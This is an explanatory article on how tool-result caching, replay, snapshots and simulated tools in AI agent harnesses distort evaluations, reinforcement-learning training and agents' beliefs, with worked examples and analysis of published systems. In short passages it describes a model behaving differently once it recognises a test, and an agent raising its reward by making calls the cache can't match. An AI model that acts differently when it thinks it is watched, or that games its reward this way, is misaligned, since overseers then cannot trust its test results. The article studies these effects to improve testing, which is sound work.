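# How caching and replay distort the evaluation of AI agents and what agents believe about the world

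## What are caching and replay in agent systems, and why are they used?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It requests an action, such as a web search or a purchase, reads the result and chooses the next action. Caching and replay answer those requests from storage. A cache stores earlier results and returns them when a request is repeated, instead of running it again. Replay answers the agent from a recording of an earlier run. Developers use both to make agents faster and cheaper, to repeat tests under the same conditions, and to keep untested models away from live systems. The drawback is that the agent normally can't tell a stored answer from a live one, even when a live request would return something different.

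### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which names a tool and supplies its arguments, for example `check_stock("lamp")`. The software around the model, called the harness, passes the call to the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads at its next step. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, lists four things that every agent harness must supply: this loop, an interface to tools, management of what the model reads, and controls that work even if the model ignores its instructions. Testers also use "harness" for the software that sets tasks and grades the outcome. De Macedo calls this an evaluation harness and distinguishes it from an agent harness because it acts after the task rather than during it.

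The model sees the world only through the harness. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) includes what the model sees and how observations reach it in its account of what a harness determines. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) makes the same point about its test environments, where the agent has only the tool descriptions and the results the tools return.

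Researchers usually write this down as a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model of acting in a world that one cannot see directly. The world state s is everything outside the model that tool results depend on, such as files, databases, web pages and the time. An action a is a tool call, and an observation o is a tool result. *PABU* (2026), a paper on how agents keep track of their progress, uses two probabilities: T(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a moves the world from s to s′, and O(o | s′, a) is the chance that the tool then returns o. The agent never sees s. It has a belief b about s, meaning how likely it takes each possible state to be. An ideal reasoner would update that belief by Bayes' rule:

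b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum gives the probability of each state of the world after the action, and the factor in front of it weights that probability by how well the state fits the observation. Language models do not normally write out this calculation, but their beliefs show in what they write and do next.

Suppose an agent for a lamp shop reads the stock level and gets 12, places a customer's order for five lamps, and then reads the level again. The order tool returns only "request received". Nobody else is buying, and one order in ten fails. (The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) uses the same odds for a command to turn off the lights, which may fail because of network delay or a system error.) Before the second reading, the agent should assign a 90% probability to a level of 7 and 10% to a level of 12, and a live reading will show which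 is correct.

Now suppose the harness answers the second reading from a cache of the first. The agent reads 12 whether or not the order succeeded, so the reading carries no information about the order and the belief should stay at 90 to 10. But an agent that takes the reading as live will think it describes the current state s′ rather than the state before the order. It will become certain that the order failed, and may well order five more lamps.

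### Why developers use stored results

The most obvious reason to reuse tool results is to save time and money. *ToolCaching* (Zhai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) puts a web search at 0.7 to 2 seconds and about $5 per thousand calls. It also reports that over 40% of tool calls in a film recommendation dataset repeated an earlier one. For instance, when a user asks for the top five films and then the top five science-fiction films, the agent looks up some of the same titles twice. Waiting costs even more in training because expensive processors sit idle until a tool finishes, as measured in *TVCACHE* (Vijaya Kumar, Kataria and colleagues, 2026).

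Developers also want repeatable tests. Comparing two versions of an agent is only fair if both face the same environment, and live websites change. *WebForge* (2026) cites an earlier count in which 12% of sampled tasks from Mind2Web, a collection of tasks on real websites, expired within a year. An agent may fail such a task because it made a mistake or because a page has moved. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) avoids this problem by hosting its own 20 web applications and starting every task from a fresh copy. Companies that test their agents after each code change face a similar problem. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) describes running these tests against live models and services as "slow, expensive, and not reproducible".

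Caching and replay are also used for safety, since an untested model should not act on live systems. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a system for turning recorded failures into tests and includes six small failure cases. In one, a trading agent's tool treats a dollar amount as a number of shares and sells about $190,000 of stock on a request for about $1,000. A developer who repairs that tool needs to rerun the case without selling anything. The same concern applies to whole training runs. In October 2026, OpenAI ended internet access for frontier models in training after a series of incidents, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments for both training and evaluation.

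### Ways to answer without the live tool

A harness can avoid calling the live tool or model in several ways, which differ in what they store and therefore in how they fail.

| Method | Stored | Computed afresh | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached tool result | The result of an earlier call, filed under a cache key | The model's responses, and any tool call that the store cannot answer | The world has changed since the first call, sometimes through the agent's own actions |
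| Replayed recording | The tool results of an earlier run, often with the model's responses | Whatever the tester chooses to run live | The agent departs from the recorded run, and the stored results no longer fit |
| Snapshot | A copy of pages, files or a whole machine at one moment | The model's responses and, in a copied machine, the tools too | The copy ages, and anything outside it is missing |
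| Tool simulator | At most a description of the starting state and a log of calls | The model's responses and the tool results, which another language model invents | Invented results contradict each other or differ from the real tool's |
| Stored model responses | What the model wrote earlier | Usually the grading and surrounding code, sometimes the tools | The test measures an old model or old instructions, or old decisions meet new tool results |

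**Cached tool results.** A cache treats two requests as the same if they have the same cache key. If the key contains only the tool's name and arguments, both stock readings in the lamp shop have the same key, so the second is a cache hit and the agent gets the stored 12. Zhai and colleagues sort tool calls into lookups and commands and never cache the commands. If commands were cached, a second customer's identical order could return a stored "request received" without reaching the warehouse.

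**Replayed recordings.** Chronicle saves the input and output of each model call, tool call and routing decision. On replay, it answers the first stock check with the first stored result and the second with the second, so an agent that orders five lamps between the checks correctly sees 12 and then 7. But if a new version of the agent orders three lamps instead, the replay still returns 7, while the live shop would show 9. Chawla and Koul acknowledge that replay is faithful only if a tool's output depends on its recorded input alone, which is not true of a tool that reads a clock or a database. The stock check fails this condition because it reads a database.

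Replaying too much can also hide the effect of a fix. In the trading case, a replay that answers every call from the recording returns the bad sale even after a developer has fixed the tool, because the tool's code never runs. In all six cases, this kind of replay failed both the faulty code and the repaired code. Chawla and Koul got the right verdict on all six by replaying only the model call that led up to the mistake and running the tool's code. They wrote both the simulated cases and the repairs, so the result shows that the mechanism works but gives little evidence of how many real faults it would catch.

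A harness that returns recorded responses in their original order also fails when an agent swaps two harmless lookups, because each lookup gets the other's answer. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* therefore matches calls by their arguments and the simulated state of the session. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that the tester still needs a rule for calls that match nothing in the recording.

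**Snapshots.** How a snapshot responds to an agent depends on what it copies. Saved web pages would show the lamp shop's 12 on both readings, and the order button might lead nowhere. *TimeWarp* (2026) raises this objection to testing agents on the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, because it holds a finite set of recorded states and an agent that steps outside them gets an error. In *WebAnything*, Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this problem by using captured material to rebuild working copies of websites, 244 of them so far. In a working copy of the shop's whole system, the order goes through and the second reading is 7. But only the agent's actions change anything, so no other customer buys a lamp, no delivery arrives, and prices stay as they were on the day of the copy.

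**Tool simulators** generate replies without running the real tool. Strands Agents' *Tool Simulation*, part of the documentation for an agent-building toolkit, describes a language model that writes each reply in the format the developer has declared for the tool. For the second stock reading, the model will probably write 7 if it has a record of the order and does the subtraction. It has that record only if the developer has configured the stock tool and the order tool to share a history.

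**Stored model responses.** The harness can instead store what the model wrote and may let the tools run live. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), works this way if the user turns on its cache. According to UK AISI's *Caching* page, the cache key includes the model's name, the full message history, the sampling settings and the available tools, and a stored response lasts a week by default. If the lamp shop's first reading is now 3, the message history differs from the stored one and the model generates a new response. The key also includes the repetition number, so ten attempts at a task produce ten separate responses instead of reusing one. However, if the model's name is an alias, the provider may point it at a newer version while the cache keeps returning the old version's responses.

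Other tools use narrower keys. Laminar, which makes a debugger for agents, leaves out the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) so that a developer can rewrite it without losing the stored responses. However, every response up to the first cache miss still comes from the old instructions. agent-eval-kit's *Record & Replay* mode grades saved answers, so a developer can test a grader without running the agent again. It relies on the developer to change a version label whenever the agent changes.

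Replaying an agent run can fail if the model's responses were stored but the tools' results were not. In *NovaFabric*, a paper on a system for keeping auditable records of agent runs, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) replayed ten tool-using workloads with every model response served from storage. Only two ran to completion, and he traced the eight failures to the lack of stored tool results.

### Prompt caching

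Prompt caching, despite its similar name, serves a different purpose: it saves the model's server from processing the same text repeatedly. An agent sends its whole conversation to the model again at every step. With prompt caching, the server keeps the intermediate numbers it computed for that text, called key-value tensors, and reuses them when a new request begins with the same text. OpenAI explains in its documentation that the cache holds these tensors rather than the text, and that the model still generates a new response. In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) measured 41–80% lower costs for research agents running on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Prompt caching doesn't make tool results any older, so if the second stock reading was live, it remains live.

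According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching* guide, responses are identical with and without the cache. On some open-source servers, caching can change the response. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) ran 80 tool-using episodes with cache reuse on and off, holding everything else fixed. Reuse can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding and occasionally leads the model to choose a different word. If that word is part of a tool call, the rest of the episode may also change. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, outputs differed between the two settings in 37.4% of episodes at 16-bit precision and in 82.5% with the weights compressed to four bits.

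On school mathematics problems, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable net change in accuracy. So prompt caching can add noise to a test, which is a reason to run the test more than once, but it does not give the agent outdated information about the world. It is unclear how far these rates apply to the large commercial services, which run different software.

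### What stored results can distort

The most visible effect is a wrong score. An agent that orders twice because of a stale reading fails a task that it might have passed in a live shop. The score can also be too high. If a recording returns 7 regardless of what the agent ordered, an agent that ordered the wrong number of lamps may pass.

Stored results may also affect whether the model believes it is being tested. A shop may look artificial if its clock never moves or if two readings contradict each other, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

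Finally, caching and replay can give the agent false beliefs about the world and its own actions. It may mistake last month's stock level for today's. It may conclude that a successful order failed, or tell the customer that five lamps are on their way when the order produced only a stored confirmation.

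## When does a cached tool result become wrong?

A cached tool result is wrong if the live tool would now return something different. What a tool returns can depend on the arguments a, the world state s, the time t and chance ω:

r = f(a, s, t, ω)

Time is strictly part of the world state, but it has its own letter, t, because it changes even when nobody acts. A cache compares only keys. It is safe if any two requests with the same key would get the same result, so the key must capture everything in a, s, t and ω that affects r.

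A calculator's result depends only on its arguments, so the tool's name and arguments are enough for a cache key, but a share price also depends on the time. *Tool Result Caching*, a documentation page for the agent-building framework Agno, says developers should cache only reads whose results depend on the arguments alone, because the key leaves out changeable state. Yet the page's first example caches results from a tool that looks up Apple's current share price. Agno keeps stored results for an hour by default.

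Sometimes the missing information is in an earlier call. Vijaya Kumar and colleagues give the example of an agent that loads a video and then asks for captions of certain segments. The caption call names the segments but not the video, so a cache shared between tasks could return captions from the wrong video.

A key can also contain too much. Adding the exact time to every key would prevent stale results (stored results that differ from what the live tool would return now), but no request would match an earlier one.

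Randomness in a tool's output is harder to account for in a cache key. If the tool is itself a language model, it may answer the same question differently each time, and the cache stores only one of the possible answers. At best, the cached result is one that the live tool could have returned. That may be enough for an agent that needs one answer, but not for a test that repeats a task ten times to measure how much the results vary.

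### Reading a file, patching it and reading it again

Vijaya Kumar and colleagues introduce their caching system, TVCACHE, with the example of an agent fixing a bug. The agent reads a file with `cat foo.py`, applies a patch and reads the file again to check the change. If the cache key contains only the tool's name and arguments, the second read returns the unpatched file, and the agent may apply the patch again. Giving cached results a short time to live would not help, since the second read may come seconds after the first.

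TVCACHE avoids this error by using the agent's whole history of calls as the cache key. It is designed for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each task several times and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. Each attempt, or rollout, runs in its own sandbox, an isolated environment such as a container or a folder. Rollouts of the same task start from the same state and often begin with the same calls, so the cache can reuse many results.

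For each task, TVCACHE keeps a tool call graph. Each node holds a call with its arguments, its result and sometimes a snapshot of the sandbox just after the call. A path from the root is a sequence of calls that some rollout has made. When an agent makes a new call, TVCACHE uses longest-prefix matching to find the longest opening stretch of that rollout's calls, including the new one, that is already in the graph.

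Suppose the first rollout reads the file, patches it and reads it again. The graph now has a path of three nodes, and the two reads are separate nodes with different results. If a second rollout makes the same three calls, all three results come from the cache and no tool runs. If a third rollout reads the file, applies the same patch and then runs the test suite, only the first two calls match. TVCACHE copies the snapshot stored after the patch, runs the tests in the copy and adds a node. If there is no snapshot at that point, it starts a clean sandbox and runs all three calls. A rollout that applies a different patch stops matching the path at its second call, so it can't receive a file that another patch produced.

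Saving a snapshot of the sandbox after every call would be slow, so TVCACHE saves one only if the call took longer to run than the snapshot would take to save and restore. For instance, it saves a snapshot after a long compilation but not after a file read.

By default, TVCACHE assumes that every call changes the sandbox. Developers can mark a tool that doesn't, and TVCACHE then leaves that tool's calls out of the history when looking for a match. In the video task, only loading and preprocessing the video change the sandbox, so two agents that ask the same questions about the same video in a different order can share the answers.

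### What TVCACHE achieved

Vijaya Kumar and colleagues trained Qwen models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on three workloads.

| Workload | Model sizes | Average share of rollout time spent on tools | Average hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in a Linux terminal | 4 and 14 billion | 43% | 14–25% |
| Database queries | 7 billion | 7% | 33% |
| Questions about videos | 30 billion | 12% | 64% |

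The paper's headline hit rate of up to 70% comes from the video workload, where the prompt requires every rollout to begin with the same two calls. Its largest speed-up, a factor of 6.9, comes from the harder terminal tasks, where the 4-billion-parameter model's median tool time fell from 18.7 to 2.7 seconds. Only 14% of calls were hits there, too few to lower the median that much. Vijaya Kumar and colleagues attribute most of the gain to TVCACHE's preparing copies of sandboxes in advance, so that rollouts do not wait for containers to start and stop.

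The paper's expected overall speed-up of 2.9 times for database calls is also too high. A cache hit took 6.5 milliseconds instead of 56.6, which is 8.7 times faster, and the 2.9 apparently comes from multiplying 8.7 by the hit rate of 33%. But two thirds of calls still take the full time, so the average falls only to about 40 milliseconds, a speed-up of 1.4 times.

Rewards during training followed almost the same curve with and without TVCACHE on all three workloads. This is good evidence that a cache with a carefully designed key does no visible harm. The experiments didn't include a naive cache, so they don't show how much harm one would do.

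The only figure for a naive cache comes from Vijaya Kumar and colleagues' conference slides, which put "incorrect cache hits" at about 27%. The slides don't name the workload or explain how the figure was measured, and the full paper doesn't include it. It may be the share of hits that returned different text from what the live tool would have returned, or the share that came from a different call history. The second measure would overstate the problem, because a cached read of one file is still correct after a change to another. Without the method, 27% is at best a rough indication that wrong hits are common.

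### Where the guarantee stops

The TVCACHE paper describes its cache hits as guaranteed to be correct. The proof rests on the assumptions that a tool's output depends only on its arguments and the state of the sandbox, and that developers have marked the tools correctly. An identical call history then gives an identical state, but only if the tools are deterministic and nothing outside the sandbox affects them.

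Some of the paper's tools do not clearly meet these conditions. The terminal tasks include package installations, and a package server may supply a newer version next week. The caption tool sends its request to an OpenAI model, which may describe the same clip differently on a second call. In both cases TVCACHE returns a result that was correct when it was cached but may differ from what a live call would return. That may be good enough for a training run of a few days.

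Snapshots can also be incomplete. TVCACHE copies containers with Docker's commit function, which saves files but not running programs, and separately restores the environment variables and the working directory. If an earlier call started a web server in the background, the server will be missing from the copy even though the call history is the same. The next call may then fail, and TVCACHE will store the failure for later rollouts with that history.

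Keying the cache on the call history would fix the original error in the lamp shop. The order comes between the two stock readings, so the second reading has a different history and the cache can't return the first reading's 12 for it. But if another customer buys a lamp, the agent's history stays the same and the stored stock level becomes stale. A history key therefore accounts for changes the agent makes but misses changes from outside.

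### Labelling tools and clearing entries

An agent that works with live services needs another approach, because nobody can copy the whole outside world into a sandbox. Two systems ask a language model to judge which results are safe to cache and for how long.

In ToolCaching, Zhai and colleagues have the model identify commands, which the cache never stores, and suggest a time to live for other requests. The defaults are 60 seconds for real-time data, 300 seconds for computed results and an hour for static knowledge. The cache also rejects anything with a time to live of 60 seconds or less, so by default it never stores real-time data.

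Zhai and colleagues checked DeepSeek V3's labels on 50 requests and found that 98% had the right request type and 92% had the right time to live. One wrong type in 50 is encouraging, but with so small a sample the true error rate could still be as high as about 11%. Labelling a lookup as a command only wastes a call, but the opposite mistake could block a real order.

ToolCaching cut the time per task by up to 34% on film recommendations and 23% on questions that combine a search with arithmetic. Zhai and colleagues do not report how many hits were stale, and both datasets would be a weak test of staleness because they rely on facts that rarely change. The design also has no rule for removing cached lookups when a command affects them. If the model labels the lamp shop's stock level as static knowledge, the cache can keep returning 12 for up to an hour after an order.

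*Tool Cache Agent*, a paper submitted to ICLR 2026, describes a cache in which a language model classifies each tool as READ or WRITE. For a READ tool, the model labels the results as static, temporary or unsuitable for caching, and sets a time to live. For a WRITE tool, it lists the READ results that the tool makes outdated and how the two tools' arguments correspond. For example, calling `delete_order(oid)` removes every stored result of `get_order(id)` with the same order number. The paper calls this dependency-aware invalidation.

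*Tool Cache Agent* counts the errors, which Zhai and colleagues do not. The test reran 582 tool calls from a recorded set of 115 customer-service tasks for an online shop. Invalidation reduced the number of calls that returned wrong results from 35 (6% of all calls) to 6 (1%). The paper lists 175 cache hits, so at most 20% of hits were wrong without invalidation and roughly 3% with it.

The time to live played no part in this improvement, because the whole run took about seven minutes at the reported average of 0.7 seconds per call, and the shortest time to live was an hour. All six remaining errors came from hidden dependencies. One tool changes the items in an order and also updates the customer's record, but it does not take the customer's number as an argument, so the cache could not find the outdated record. The paper suggests letting the planner read the tools' code, or having developers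 list each tool's side effects.

The speed-up from caching depended on how often agents repeated the same calls. It reached 1.69 times on one set of questions but only 1.01 to 1.06 times on another, where fewer than about one call in ten was a cache hit.

Invalidation also fails when the cache receives no notice of a change. *Many Steps into One* (2026) measured this for a related kind of store, in which an agent reuses its earlier reasoning. With invalidation alone, the agent gave 125 stale answers per 10,000 queries when notices covered 80% of changes, 325 when they covered half, and 810 when there were none. Adding a detector for unannounced changes cut these to 13, 28 and 66. The case with no notices is the realistic one for an agent that reads the public web, because websites do not send change notices to outside caches.

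### How many hits are stale?

Where no notices arrive, the time to live is the main protection, and its effect is easy to calculate under simple assumptions. Suppose a source changes at random at an average rate λ and never changes back. The chance that it has stayed the same for a time u after the cache stored it is e^(−λu), so a hit on an entry of age u is stale with probability 1 − e^(−λu). If requests arrive evenly over the time to live T, every age from 0 to T is equally likely, and the stale share of hits is the average over those ages:

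(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−λu)) du = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT)

With one change every four hours on average, λ is 0.25 per hour. A time to live of one hour makes about 11.5% of hits stale, and four hours makes about 37% stale. When λT is small, the stale share is close to λT/2, so halving the time to live roughly halves it. To keep stale hits below 1% for this source, a developer would have to refetch it about every five minutes.

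Real values of λ vary enormously. Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, collected search results for 8,072 queries and fetched the pages again after one hour, 12 hours, 24 hours and seven days. From the changes they estimated a half-life for each type of content, meaning the time after which half of the pages have changed. Dividing ln 2 by the half-life gives λ, and the formula then gives these stale shares:

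| Content | Half-life | Stale hits, time to live of one hour | Stale hits, time to live of one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical facts and definitions | 22 days | 0.07% | 1.6% |
| Company and policy facts | 16 days | 0.09% | 2.1% |
| Finance and news | 15 hours | 2.3% | 40% |
| Live scores and prices | 3 hours | 11% | 82% |

A single time to live for all tools is a poor choice. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises developers to set each tool's time to live by how quickly its data changes, with minutes for weather and hours or days for reference material.

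The last row of the table is probably an underestimate. Mansoor and colleagues found that the most volatile pages, such as live scoreboards, often blocked their scraper, so it missed changes on those pages. But many changes, such as a new banner or a higher view count, don't make a stored answer wrong. A small language model judged that only 34.3% of 396 changes would.

In the same study, a cache with a fixed time to live for each type of content avoided 72% of searches, but 14.9% of its hits were stale after a day. Mansoor and colleagues instead estimate the risk that an entry is stale from its age and half-life, and reuse it only if that risk is low enough. Their system can also keep a list of search results while fetching the pages again. The system avoided 98% of searches, and 3.3% of its hits were stale. A trained model reduced the stale share to 0.1%, but it found far fewer hits on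 two outside sets of questions. Asking each website whether a page has changed would be safer, but in a live test only 11.3% of servers gave the "not modified" reply that this method needs.

A more serious weakness for agents is that the formula only works if the timing of requests is independent of the timing of changes. Agents often reread something because they have just changed it. In the file example, the second read is stale even if T is one minute and nobody else changes the file. A cache with a time to live therefore also needs invalidation or a history key to handle the agent's own changes, since the time to live only handles changes from outside.

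### What wrong hits do to training

A wrong cache hit spoils one task for a deployed agent, but in reinforcement learning it can also change how the model behaves afterwards, because training rewards whatever worked with the cached results.

A common training method, GRPO, compares the rollouts of one task with each other. It gives each rollout i an advantage,

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

where R is the reward, and makes the actions in rollouts with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose four rollouts all patch a file correctly. Two of them reread it, get the old text from a naive cache, patch it again and break it, for a reward of 0. The other two stop without checking and get 1. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are −1 for the rollouts that checked and +1 for those that didn't. The training step teaches the model not to check its work. That would be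 an unfortunate lesson for agents that may already trust a tool's success message too readily.

Other patterns of error do less damage. If the same wrong result makes all four rollouts fail, their rewards are equal, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the task. If wrong hits occur at random, they add noise and slow training. When a tool's output is random, caching can reduce noise, since all the rollouts get the same draw and differ only in what the model did, but the model may then learn to rely on that particular draw.

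Many teams cache tool results in training, but their cache keys, which determine when a result is reused, differ widely. *InfoAgent* (2025) stores every intermediate result because rollouts of one problem share most of their queries. *MTA-Agent* (2026) builds a fixed store from earlier runs for all five of its tools, including web search. *SearchArt* (2026) reuses search results only for identical queries, and stores web pages but not the summaries that a model writes for a particular goal. *WeAgent-MMSearch* (2026) also requires an exact match and accepts slightly less fresh results in return for predictable waiting times.

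*MM-VeriAgent* (Li, Xia et al., 2026) argues explicitly that its cache is correct. Its agent checks whether posts that combine an image and text are misleading. Each tool takes its input directly from the post, so the post and the tool's name fully determine the arguments. With results stored from five earlier runs per post, every call hit the cache and the time per post fell from 40.3 to 6.5 seconds. The paper calls it valid to replace live calls with stored results because the tools keep no state. But the nine tools include Google search, whose results change over time, and a language model, whose answers can vary by chance. The paper acknowledges in its limitations that tools with "time-varying outputs" would need finer matching and a versioned cache.

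Some systems also reuse a stored result when a new call is only similar to the original. The search agent in *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this when the Jaccard similarity of the two queries exceeds 0.85, which cut search costs by up to 40%. Jaccard similarity is the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both queries. If the items are words, "who is prime minister of Japan" and "who is deputy prime minister of Japan" share six of seven, so their similarity is 0.857 and they would count as a match. Comparing meanings instead of words can cause the same error. Mansoor and colleagues collected 20 misleading pairs of queries, such as the price of an iPhone 16 and of an iPhone 16 Pro, and a similarity score based on meaning counted all 20 as matches.

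In *CacheRL*, Islam, Thakur and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring the damage. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model entirely on stored results. About 50% of its tool calls matched a stored call exactly, another 17% got the result of a similar call, and the remaining 33% got any stored result from the same tool. In one of their examples, the agent asks for the weather in San Francisco, receives the weather in San Jose, and correctly converts San Jose's temperature to Celsius.

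To avoid penalizing the model for such errors, Islam and colleagues change the reward according to the worst match in the rollout. When every match is exact, the quality of the final answer makes up 60% of the reward, and the rest depends on process, such as whether the agent called valid tools. When the worst match is of the loosest kind, the answer counts for 10%. Process scores are nearly always high, so rollouts with the loosest matches earned more on average (0.81) than those with exact matches (0.63). An agent might therefore be able to raise its reward by making unusual calls that the cache can't match.

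Without this adjustment, the reward on held-out tasks fell from 0.779 to 0.645. Islam and colleagues take this as a sign that cache errors corrupt learning. But in their version log, the score rose from 0.607 to 0.711 when they introduced the adjustment, before reinforcement learning with that version had begun. The same revision fixed an indexing fault that had kept exact matches at 1%. So at least part of the difference seems to come from changes to the scoring and the cache rather than from what the model learned.

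Islam and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning added little to the 0.756 reached by the earlier training on examples alone. They attribute this ceiling to the quality of the cached results, which is plausible given that half of the calls get an inexact match. However, they did not run a comparison with live tools, and they name live execution as the most important next step.

No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of wrong hits on what a model learns. A direct test would train three copies of a model on the same tasks, one with no cache, one with a history-matched cache and one with a naive cache. It would then give all three live tools and compare how well they solve tasks and how often they check their work. Vijaya Kumar and colleagues have already run the training with no cache and with a history-matched cache. Rerunning a sample of the naive cache's hits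 against live tools would also show how many were wrong.

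## What happens when an agent leaves the recorded path?

A recording of an interactive session covers only the actions taken during that session. Suppose somebody records the purchase of a desk lamp on a shop's website by typing "desk lamp" into the search box and opening the second result. An agent that looks for the same lamp through the "Lighting" menu requests a page that nobody saved. A stale cache would at least have an old version of the page, but here the harness has no version at all and must still return something.

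### How soon agents leave the recording

If an agent that has matched the recording so far has probability p of matching it at the next step, its probability of finishing an n-step task without a miss is pⁿ. For 20 steps, that is 36% at p = 0.95 and 82% at p = 0.99. Keeping 90% of 20-step tasks on the recording requires a match rate of about 99.5% per step. In one batch of tasks on WebAnything's rebuilt websites, Xie and colleagues counted a median of 8 steps, but a tenth of the tasks took about 21 or more. After the first miss, further misses probably become more likely, because an unrecorded page tends to link to other unrecorded pages.

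Agents with similar scores can take very different routes. Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, tracked six agents on ten websites built for the purpose. Two small agents, Fara-7B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, completed 36% and 37% of the tasks but averaged 19 and 35 actions per task. A recording of one agent would probably cover only part of what the other does.

Even an agent that repeats every recorded click will send some requests that don't exactly match any in the recording. Web pages send many requests in the background, and some contain a timestamp or session number that changes on every visit. Each of the six demonstrations in *TRACE*, a toolkit that turns one recorded browser session into a test environment, involves hundreds to thousands of requests.

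### What the harness can return on a miss

*WARC-Bench* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on archived web pages, and its replay server displays an error if it lacks the material for a page. The benchmark limits the effect of this by keeping its 438 tasks short, such as picking a date in a calendar, and by grading the final state of the page instead of the route. A later version of Seyedkazemi Ardebili's NovaFabric is stricter. By default, it ends the replay at the first call without a recorded response, and also reports a divergence if a recorded response remains unused.

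Stopping the run when an agent leaves the recorded path is sensible for debugging, since the developer learns that the recording no longer applies. For scoring, however, counting a stopped run as a failure penalises the agent for taking another route, and excluding it leaves only the runs that resemble the recording. Suppose two agents would each complete 80% of 20-step tasks on the live site, and a single step that doesn't match the recording fails the whole task. If the first agent matches the recording at 99% of steps and the second at 95%, they will score about 65% and 29%.

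TRACE first compares the request's method and address with the recording. If that fails, it looks for the recorded address with the most similar characters, and a language model can break ties. *Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) instead uses rules written for each site to remove timestamps and session numbers before matching, and falls back on looser matching.

Removing a timestamp before matching requests is harmless, but matching by similarity can return the wrong response, just as it can in a cache. For example, an agent that searches for lamps under $40 may get the recorded list of lamps under $50. A loose match can also hide an agent's mistake. If the harness ignores the contents of a submitted form, an agent that enters the wrong delivery address still gets the recorded confirmation page.

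Kar and colleagues keep a recorded site only if their agent, based on Qwen3-VL-32B, completes the task with the stored responses. This removes broken recordings and leaves 15,600 environments. But the check only shows that a task can be solved by that agent's route, so the collection may still be unfair to an agent that takes a different one.

TRACE has an optional setting that sends requests with no recorded match to the real website. The agent gets a correct answer, but the test is no longer repeatable or isolated, and the answer may be much newer than the recorded pages around it. A harness can also reach live systems when the developer believes it is offline. Seyedkazemi Ardebili replayed a run containing one model call and one remote login, both with stored responses. The process received the stored model response but tried to open a real connection to the recorded machine. The connection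 failed only because the machine was unreachable.

A tool simulator is the most flexible option because it can answer any request. The simulating model typically receives the tool's documentation and the call's arguments, sometimes with examples of real results and a summary of earlier calls, but it does not have the real tool's data. If the agent looks up a customer who exists in the real database, the simulator must invent a record for that customer or report that there is none.

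Many harnesses combine these options, and the results can then contradict each other. Suppose the lamp shop's recorded product page shows 12 lamps in stock, a live price lookup shows that the lamp has been discontinued, and a simulator confirms the agent's order with a made-up order number that isn't in the recorded order history. Each result is believable alone, but a real shop wouldn't return all of them. An agent that checks its work will notice the missing order and may place another, while an agent that doesn't check will report success and may get the higher score.

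### StableToolBench and its successor

The best-known mixture of this kind is the benchmark *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024). Its predecessor, ToolBench, had agents call thousands of public web services. Guo, Cheng and colleagues found that only 44.4% of these calls still worked, and they could not reproduce the published scores.

StableToolBench puts a server between the agent and the services. The server looks up each call in a cache, using a key made of the tool's category, its name, the function and the arguments. If the call isn't in the cache, the server tries the live service. If that fails too, GPT-4 Turbo writes a result from the documentation and up to five stored examples. The server then saves the final response in the cache, whether it came from the live service or GPT-4 Turbo.

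The new server made scores much steadier. When Guo and colleagues disabled up to half of the working tools in the original setup, scores fell considerably. With the new server, the changes stayed within the normal variation between evaluations. But later agents can't tell an invented result in the cache from a real one, and the cache key doesn't include earlier calls, even those that should have changed the answer.

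Their measurements also show how much a recording favours the agents that made it. The cache answered about 97% of calls from four agents whose earlier runs had helped fill it, but only 76–91% of calls from four newer ones. With a 97% hit rate, a task with five calls would stay entirely within the cache 86% of the time, but this falls to about 25% with a 76% hit rate. The lowest rates came from newer agents that backtrack and try another route after a dead end.

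The number of stored results poorly predicted what share of calls the cache could answer. An earlier version of the cache had 92% of the final entries but answered only about 35% of calls. Presumably the last 8% of entries came largely from runs of the same or similar agents on the same questions.

Guo and colleagues also asked three people to compare real and simulated results from 70 tools. The judges couldn't reliably tell them apart and, if anything, found the simulated ones more realistic. But the simulated results only had to be plausible. A weather tool, for example, had to give a reasonable temperature, not the actual one. Plausible results are enough to test whether an agent can choose a tool and fill in its arguments, but they are little help in testing whether its final answer would be true.

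In a follow-up, *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that plausible results could still distort scores. They ran three models on 158 new tasks with real tools, with tools simulated by GPT-4o, and with tools simulated by MirrorAPI, a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on about 95,000 requests and responses. Agents scored significantly lower with GPT-4o than with real tools, while their scores with MirrorAPI were close to the real ones.

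MirrorAPI's advantage depends partly on having been trained on the tools it simulates. On a 100-point measure of how closely its wording matched the real response, it scored 74–86 for successful calls to tools in its training data but 36 for those to new tools. GPT-4o scored only 13 on the new ones. The 158 tasks probably relied mostly on familiar tools, because MirrorAPI's training data covered nearly all the services Guo and colleagues collected. The close match in scores may therefore not hold for a company's private tools.

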